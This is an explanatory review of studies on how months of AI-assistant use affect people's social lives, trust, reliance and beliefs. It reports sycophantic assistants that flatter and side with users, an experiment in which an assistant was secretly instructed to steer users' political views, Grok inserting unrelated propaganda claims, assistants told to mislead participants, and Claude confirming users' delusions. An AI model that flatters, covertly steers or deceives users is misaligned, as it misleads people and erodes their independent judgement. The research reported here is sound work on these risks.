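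The researchers think that the sycophantic assistant changed the standard by which people judged their friends and family. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points, and those with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. Ruth might find her sister harder work after getting used to an assistant that never argues. A one-session experiment with 592 people found a similar effect. After talking to a sycophantic assistant, participants expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further.

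Another explanation is that sycophantic assistants turn users against the people they are complaining about. In a test with a further 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. That doesn't rule out a gradual effect over 12 conversations.

The group without an assistant might have shown whether any of these assistants made people's social lives worse than having none. But that group answered only the opening and closing surveys, and the article compares the assistants with one another. It reports that 90% of the no-AI group finished, but not how satisfied they were. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 is therefore evidence about sycophancy, but it can't show whether the neutral assistant raised or lowered satisfaction.

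In the sycophancy trial, people felt more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on, whether it was sycophantic or neutral, while in Kirk and colleagues' trial they felt less understood. Differences between the trials may explain this, since they used different models and questions, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were debating policy. Repeated use therefore does not always make people feel less understood.

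#### What people choose

In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

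Each conversation had only three exchanges. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm assistant appeals most at the start, so some of those who chose the sycophantic version might have tired of it by the third week. But developers often train assistants on people's ratings of single interactions, which may favour whatever makes a good first impression.

### Giving up assistants for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 services. Since 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, the study is more about ordinary use than companionship.

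People who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also reported seeing more people in person and having more support. When asked what had changed, some said they had taken questions to friends, relatives or colleagues instead of an AI, such as by asking their family for recipes. About 42% described little or no change in their social lives, and about 9% described a bad or mixed change.

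This result is consistent with the sycophancy trial, where time spent with others did not change. Zhao and colleagues compared having an assistant with not having one, but both groups in the sycophancy trial had an assistant. If assistants in general replace some human contact, the loss would not show up as a difference between those two groups.

This result should be treated with caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up may expect to feel better for it. Those who kept to the two-week ban earned an $80 bonus, while the one-day group earned $5.71. About 86% of the two-week group completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this difference.

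The trial found no significant change in people's general emotional state during the two weeks. If most ordinary users were emotionally dependent, many should have felt worse without AI. But every participant had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most attached users would probably have refused.

The reduction in loneliness was greater for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. People may make an assistant a bigger part of their routine the longer they use it. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

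### Reasons to doubt a general harm

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no harm on average. After 21 days, people who had chatted with Replika were no lonelier than people who had played word games, and their relationships and social health were no worse. In the first two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and someone to talk to, but this difference had gone by the last day.

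The study also has the most direct evidence against the idea that chatbots are unusually habit-forming. Among participants who answered a follow-up four weeks after it ended, 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting. This was a demanding comparison because the games were the *New York Times* crossword, Wordle and Connections, which are known for bringing people back every day. Still, most people who had chatted with Replika for three weeks stopped without being asked to.

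Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, with about 78 in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference like the one in the sycophancy trial, about 0.2 standard deviations, would have required nearly 400 people in each group. The null result is good evidence against a large average harm from ten minutes a day, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

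Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial also became less lonely on average, though perhaps not because of the chatbot. These findings are consistent with the absence of lasting benefits in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because a conversation can make someone less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. Temporary relief may still be worth having for a person who has nobody to call.

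Some people could also keep coming back because chatbots relieve their loneliness. In Folk and Dunn's year-long panel, isolated people later used chatbots more. If a chatbot eases loneliness for an hour but doesn't change its cause, the person will have the same reason to use it the next day.

### Who becomes attached?

The answer depends partly on the user. In the Replika study, people who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive. But participants' scores on a separate questionnaire about social health were not related to how humanlike they found the chatbot, so they may have overestimated its effect.

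In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people who already had AI companions a plain chatbot to talk to once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. This suggests that users can carry a way of relating from one chatbot to another, even when the new one isn't designed to invite it. The study included only companion users, so people without that experience might continue to see the chatbot as a tool.

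Use can also become more personal over time. Zhang and colleagues twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots a year later, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But another 108 people, about a quarter of those who answered the second survey, had stopped using Character.AI by then.

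Suh and colleagues asked 114 adults why they used AI, and a year later asked them about problematic use, the kind that people struggle to control. Those with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, later reported more problematic use. People who said they used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties also reported more problems. This emotional use was the main explanation for the link between motives and problematic use, and explained more of it than how often people used AI.

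Suh and colleagues measured emotional purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The association might mean that someone who starts with spreadsheets develops problematic use once the conversations turn to feelings. But some of it may come from overlapping questions, because the original scale for problematic use also covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is close to "managing my feelings".

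Mental-health conditions, loneliness and impulsiveness at the start did not predict problematic use in this sample, although 114 people are too few to rule out small effects. Similarly, psychologically more vulnerable people in the Replika study didn't report a greater effect on their relationships. These results count against the idea that only fragile people are at risk, but both studies were small, and people in a severe crisis are unlikely to join or complete a study.

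### How many users are emotionally reliant?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", according to the newsletter Platformer. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The news site Gizmodo reports that signs of this attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages, or about 5.4 million a week. That is an average of four or five messages per person in the group.

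Other measures give much higher figures, because they count different things.

| What counts | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of heightened attachment, by OpenAI's estimate (Platformer) | Weekly users of ChatGPT | 0.15% in a given week |
| An average score above the midpoint for problematic use (Suh and colleagues) | 114 adults from an earlier experiment | 6.1% |
| Liking fell while wanting rose (Kirk and colleagues) | British adults assigned an assistant for four weeks | 23.0% |

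OpenAI's figure is probably the narrowest, because a person can depend on an assistant without writing anything that reveals it. The figure also covers only one week, so the share over a year would be higher if different people show such signs in different weeks. The estimate comes from the company that sells the product, and it measures "potentially heightened" attachment, which is not the same as dependence.

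The 6.1% is seven people, so the true share in a similar population could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. All seven averaged below "somewhat agree" on the questions about problems. Suh and colleagues left out the scale's questions about irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. Those questions come closest to emotional dependence, so the 6.1% measures something slightly different. The profiles show that the 23% includes people whose feelings barely changed.

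### Small averages and a troubled minority

The average effects in these studies are mostly small, but a small average can include large effects on some people. For example, the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction between the sycophantic and neutral assistants could have come from everyone with the sycophantic one losing 0.19 points, which few of them would notice. Or one person in ten might have lost 1.9 points, a serious drop on a 7-point scale, while the other nine lost nothing.

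The sycophancy trial offers some evidence for the first pattern, because its main effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. A slight loss of satisfaction could matter a great deal in total if it were spread over hundreds of millions of users. However, the researchers could check only the traits they had measured, and the people most affected may have some other trait in common.

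In OpenAI's usage logs, signs of emotional involvement were concentrated in a small minority of heavy voice users, which points towards the second pattern. Some users also report distress when a companion service closes, which suggests that some attachments are much stronger than the trial averages indicate.

Ordinary trials are a poor way to study such people. If OpenAI's 0.15% applied to the 2,028 participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, only about three would have shown signs of heightened attachment, spread over five settings of the steering vector. Even if a warm assistant had seriously harmed all three, the averages would hardly have changed. Suh and colleagues recommend recruiting heavier users and people who already struggle to control their use. Researchers could follow these people closely, but would find it harder to justify an experiment that assigned them a more seductive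 assistant.

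## Does experience make people's trust in assistants more accurate?

People can use an assistant every day without becoming attached to it and still misjudge how far to trust it. Experiments so far suggest that trust becomes more accurate mainly when people find out whether the assistant's answers were right. Regular users see far more answers than newcomers, but they may not find out which ones were right.

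### Trust in competence and trust in intentions

Gabriel and colleagues call trust in an assistant's abilities *competence trust*, and trust in its motives or its developer's *alignment trust*.

Experience teaches people more about how competent an assistant is than about whose interests it serves. If Ruth's assistant puts the wrong date in a letter to a tenant, the tenant will probably complain. But suppose she asks it to recommend a boiler repair firm, and it favours firms that pay its developer. The boiler works afterwards, and she never sees the cheaper firms it left out. Even after a hundred successful repairs, she would know little about why it recommends the firms it does.

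Alignment trust can also grow for reasons unrelated to how the assistant behaves where users can't see. Gabriel and colleagues cite evidence that human-like features make a system seem friendly and familiar, and that a warm, personal manner can make up for unreliability.

A 2020 review found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with use. Trust in AI without a physical body tended to start high and fall, possibly because people expected too much at first. If assistants followed the second pattern, experience alone would correct excessive trust.

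### Why good answers reduce checking

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant 100 questions a month about tenancy rules. In January it gets 10 wrong, and she checks 80% of its answers against an official guide. By December it gets 2 wrong. She has noticed the improvement and now checks 5%.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Answers she checks | 80 | 5 |
| Errors she catches, on average | 8 | 0.1 |
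| Errors that get through | 2 | 1.9 |

The assistant makes a fifth as many errors, but about two still get through each month. (The sums assume that she picks answers to check at random and that a check always reveals an error.)

Ruth may still be better off, because she gets the same result with 75 fewer checks a month. In December, she finds an error in only one of every 50 checks, so a one-minute check is worth doing only when an error would lose her more than 50 minutes, compared with 10 minutes in January. She can reasonably stop checking the day of the bin collection, but the danger is that she will also stop checking the notice period for an eviction, which she should keep checking.

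Similar things happen with other machines. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research on *automation complacency*, in which people who monitor a reliable system check it less as its failures become rarer. A related problem, *automation bias*, is following a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people more reason to stop making an effort. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters who assessed résumés. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more critical and got better at working with it.

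Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for people who are looking for them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports image-labelling experiments in which people missed targets more often when targets were scarce. Combining several people's judgements usually helped, but in one experiment where only 10% of images contained a target, it made misses more common, because the typical person usually missed the target and so the majority did too.

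*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that the amount employers must pay people to stay alert rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. An organisation might even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert. An AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others would be a better choice, because staff would know where to look for errors.

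Some evidence suggests that trust and checking are less closely linked in everyday use. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much they trusted chatbots and how often they said they checked the answers. About 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. More people said they always verified facts (68%) than creative ideas (37%).

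However, people may say they check more than they do. Excluding five participants who gave the same answer to every question moved the correlation to −0.12, which is in the expected direction but could still be due to chance. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether they had checked more when they were new to chatbots.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report a Google DeepMind trial that followed people's trust over five consecutive days. Each day, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes asking an assistant for advice on a set topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

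- The control group's assistant had no personal information and remembered nothing between sessions.
- The memory group's assistant received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations.
- The survey group's assistant received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the participant had completed beforehand.

Participants in every group came to see the assistant as more competent, more useful and closer to them, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily changes were small. Closeness, for example, averaged 4.2 and rose by about 0.15 points a day.

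These ratings rose even in the control group, whose assistant had no more information about its users on the fifth day than on the first. Participants' ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change, so they seem to have gained confidence in the assistant without finding its replies better suited to them.

The trial did not measure whether the advice was good, so the rise in trust doesn't mean that participants trusted the assistant too much. They may have underrated it at first and then judged it more accurately. The rise differs from the older finding that trust in AI without a body tends to fall. One possible reason is that bad relationship advice rarely fails in an obvious way, at least within five days.

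#### What personalisation changed

Participants noticed the personalisation, but it mostly made no difference. Perceived closeness, competence and usefulness rose at similar rates in all three groups. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take advice, though the survey group later partly caught up. The memory assistant had no stored memories on the first day, so the different instructions given to the personalised assistants may explain the early gap.

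On the last day, the assistant suggested new uses for a household object, some of which were impossible. Participants believed their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible uses. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

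The researchers could use this test to compare the three assistants, but they ran it only once, so they couldn't tell whether five days of use had made people easier to mislead.

#### Asking other people

After the trial, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Participants in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking humans, while those in the survey group were about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before.

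Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a file of facts seems more like a machine than one that recalls yesterday's conversation, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. But this doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose assistant remembered nothing.

As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, every group used AI, so AI alone may not explain the changes over the five days. Thinking about difficult relationships every day might make anyone less willing to ask friends for advice, and people may rate an assistant differently as they get used to the questions. Some people who disliked the assistant may also have dropped out, since 108 of the 1,107 who completed the first session did not complete all five.

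### Do people notice wrong answers?

Researchers can measure misplaced trust more directly with questions that have a correct answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

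In three experiments with 1,372 people, participants could consult an assistant that answered some puzzles correctly and gave the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure partly reflects how hard the puzzles were, because many people would have made the same mistakes alone. Participants without an assistant got 46% right. Those with one got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was wrong. Both scores include puzzles on which they chose not to consult it. Wrong advice therefore lowered their score by about 14 percentage points.

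Participants with the assistant were also more confident than those without it (77 versus 65 out of 100), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

#### Learning from a bad record

A person might follow one wrong answer but become wary after several. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. In one experiment, the assistant argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. On the fifth, which the participant had already answered correctly and confidently, it argued for a wrong answer. Half the participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

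The table gives the share who abandoned their correct answer on the fifth question.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad assistant when they received feedback, but the assistant's record made no significant difference when they didn't. An earlier experiment also gave no feedback and ended with a question that participants were unsure about. The assistant persuaded 90% of people after it had been right every time and 89% after it had been wrong every time.

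Feedback also has a downside, as the 67% figure shows. These participants had good reason to trust an assistant that had been right four times out of four, and this made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. Trust that matches an assistant's record can still be misplaced on a particular answer.

People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first conversation of the earlier experiment, when the assistant disagreed with participants, it persuaded 88% of them when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. Participants felt sure about these questions, so they may have known enough to recognize some of the bad arguments. But resisting a wrong answer did not make them more cautious later, perhaps because nobody confirmed that they had been right.

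Feedback helped participants judge how reliable an assistant was, but they still could not work out why it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had told the model to mislead people, yet participants who used the consistently wrong version rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

In a final experiment, which included feedback, some participants had a human adviser instead of an AI. The AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive on the last question than a mixed record did (90% against 55%). For the human advisers, the difference was small and could have been due to chance (51% against 45%).

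These experiments took place in a single sitting, and most of the participants were psychology students. No popular assistant is wrong every time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, has the same limitation, because it used questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

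#### Expecting the wrong errors

Users may also draw the wrong conclusions from experience. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tested how people predicted ChatGPT's performance on maths problems where its success was unrelated to how hard humans found them. Participants expected it to do badly on problems that people find hard, and still did after seeing many results. Someone who watches an assistant solve a difficult equation may therefore trust it too readily with a simple sum.

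### When experience improves judgement

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than just trusting it less. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, though. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which mattered more.

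Chess gives players prompt feedback too, since a bad move often loses the game. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that a study tracking chess players over time found that how they used AI feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated. A field study of logistics professionals found that their trust grew even though they recognised the AI's imperfections. Their growing trust could be well calibrated, because an imperfect tool can still deserve more trust than a newcomer gives it.

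Experienced users may also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data from Anthropic on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every action to watching for problems. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and the product was improving at the same time.

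Other users check AI output less as they understand the work less. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and then relied on it more. One student gave the AI the most control over the parts of a project they understood least. The AI changed so many things at once that the student could not tell whether it was on the right track, and the program never worked as intended.

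Experience with AI can improve people's judgement about when using it is acceptable without improving their judgement about when to trust it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. In the last wave, about 70% said that using AI in academic assessments was cheating, and about 70% said that using it for professional problems was not. These views were clear, but respondents' trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to check its work.

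It is hard to say which of these outcomes is more common. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last one session, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

### Why calibration expires

Even a user who has learned when to trust an assistant can't rely on that knowledge for long, because developers keep changing the model. Suppose Ruth discovers that her assistant often miscounts notice periods but gets deposit rules right. An update then fixes the counting but introduces mistakes about deposits. If she keeps checking only the dates, she will waste time and miss the new errors.

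Gabriel and colleagues warn that people who know an older version of an assistant may underestimate what an updated one can do, since it may have become more persuasive or gained the ability to make payments. The change can be abrupt. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 while Jones and colleagues were still running their experiments, so they had to use GPT-5 for the last one. Anyone who had spent months learning GPT-4.5's weaknesses would have had to learn the new model's from scratch.

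This takes longer when the assistant is better. In January, Ruth's checks found eight errors. In December, the assistant gets 2 answers in 100 wrong and she checks 5% of all its answers, so she can expect to find one error in every 1,000 answers, or one every ten months. If an update doubled the error rate, she would still find only one error every five months, and the developer might release another version before she noticed.

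Knowledge of a subject stays useful for longer than knowledge of a particular model. If Ruth understands tenancy law, she can judge an answer from any version of the assistant, unless she has relied on it for so many years that she has forgotten much of what she knew.

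## Can an assistant change what its users believe over months?

A single conversation with an assistant can change what people think, though most of the change fades. There is much less evidence that months of ordinary use gradually shift people's beliefs. An assistant could influence beliefs by any of three routes:

- In *open persuasion*, the assistant argues for a position and the user can see that it is arguing.
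- In *covert steering*, the assistant follows a hidden instruction to favour a position and slips it into conversations about other things.
- In *unintended drift*, nobody is trying to persuade anyone, but the assistant keeps agreeing with the user or gives millions of users the same default answer.

Ruth's assistant might argue for rent control because she asked to hear the case for it, praise it in passing because the assistant's developer wants her to support it, or agree with whatever she already thinks about it.

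### One open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

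AI seems to persuade better than people do because it writes more. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

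Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. Among the people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could have been chance. AI also raised more money for charity than the canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

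*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models are also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation that the researchers designed to persuade them, whereas ordinary users mostly want help with something else.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

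In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to spot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something subtler. They built their own assistant, with features similar to ChatGPT's, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

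- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- The other 632 used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The assistant's hidden instruction was to bring up basic income only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. After eight weeks, the researchers asked participants three questions about basic income and combined the answers.

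| Shift towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of covert steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Combined score, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for payments of $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift could be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The combined score is more sensitive and gives slightly better evidence of a real effect, but the lower end of its interval is zero.

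#### Why the effect was so small

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the steered group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested money-related topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. The researchers had chosen the topic partly because it connects to so many everyday conversations. Only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, which were weeks away.

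The covert conversations' smaller effect isn't fully explained by how rarely the assistant argued its assigned side. For people with whom it did, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark probably persuades less than a debate. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

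The comparison also favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure but still under a third of the open one. This is only a rough check, because these people were not a random group.

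Nobody knows how long either effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was small. If the change in opinion on basic income fades as changes did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the 21 points would disappear within months.

The steered group was slightly more likely than the ordinary group to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Their trust in the assistant and how much they used it did not change detectably. A company that steered its users harder would probably persuade more of them, but it would also be easier to catch.

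### Does slow influence add up?

The worry about slow influence is that nudges too small to notice might change a user's beliefs after hundreds of repetitions. This can happen only if the topic keeps coming up and some of each nudge's effect lasts until the next.

Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew from week to week. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would have to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the two groups' views shifted by about the same amount.

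This is good evidence that a hidden instruction doesn't automatically cause a large change of opinion when people use an assistant daily. It is weaker evidence about repetition, because the average person in the steered group had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The experiment can't show what a hundred such conversations would do over three years. Ruth seldom mentions basic income but talks about her sister most evenings, and the experiment provides little evidence about subjects that people raise that often.

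A side experiment by the same researchers gives some idea of how quickly influence fades. Before the main study, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It stressed social media's benefits for mental health to half of them and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

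Suppose someone had a conversation like that every three weeks, each adding 0.17, and 40% of the accumulated effect faded in between. The total after each conversation would be 0.17, then 0.27, then 0.33. It would level off at about 0.42, more than double the effect of one conversation, because the 40% that fades would then equal the 0.17 that each new conversation adds. The real limit could be lower if people tire of the argument, or higher if repeated views become habits that fade more slowly.

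### When the assistant takes the user's side

An assistant can influence people without any hidden instruction by telling them they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side, on average, in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

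They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those with the affirming assistant felt more in the right afterwards, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. In letters to the other person in a dispute, 50% of people who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In a separate experiment with imagined disputes, whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human made no difference to these judgements.

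These gaps are between people who received affirming replies and people who received disapproving ones, so part of them may come from critical replies making people more contrite. But in the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people with a sycophantic assistant were no more certain of their views than people with a neutral one.

Two studies suggest that an assistant can make people less sure of their political views, but their results conflict on whether it can make them surer. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made political views more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots' one-sided choice of facts changed people's views, while their validation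 made the conversations enjoyable. People considered these chatbots unbiased. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports no strengthening, even when researchers had told the AI to reinforce people's views. Conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their beliefs, and this lasted for up to 21 days.

#### How agreement could mislead a careful person

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a way for false confidence to build up without any carelessness by the user. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that her sister is avoiding her or is just busy. She mentions her suspicion, and the assistant goes back over what she has told it and picks out five incidents that fit. Each incident is twice as likely if her sister is avoiding her, so each one doubles the odds:

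- She starts with odds of 1 to 1, or 50%.
- After one incident the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.
- After three they are 8 to 1, or 89%.
- After five they are 32 to 1, or 97%.

The assistant chose the incidents because they fitted Ruth's suspicion, and it would have found some whether or not the suspicion was true. Her arithmetic wrongly treats them as a fair sample of her sister's behaviour, so she has become almost certain without learning anything about which explanation is correct.

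United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model with a feedback loop, in which the AI affirms a claim, the user grows more confident and makes a bolder one, and the AI affirms that too. Both models show that drift could accumulate, but finding out whether it does would require following real people.

### Handing over beliefs, values and decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read and classify the conversations. They looked for signs of three risks: that a user would form false beliefs about reality, hand moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make decisions that depend on the user's own values.

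Of the three severe risks, false beliefs were the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these cases, Claude might confirm a user's belief that they were the target of a government plot. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

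Milder cases were much more common, especially on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one kind of moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. For example, some users asked Claude to decide whether a partner was "toxic", or had it write every message to someone they were dating.

The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that went against their own values, and some said of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed case of harm involving moral judgements. These figures are probably too low, since people may never notice the harm or return to mention it.

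#### Is it becoming more common?

Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards more personal conversations can't fully explain the rise.

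The cause of the rise is unclear. It roughly followed the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more open about their problems. Fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of those rated.

Users rated risky conversations higher than average, including those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave lower ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their values. Developers may therefore learn from ratings about a message that someone regrets sending, but not about a delusion that the user still believes.

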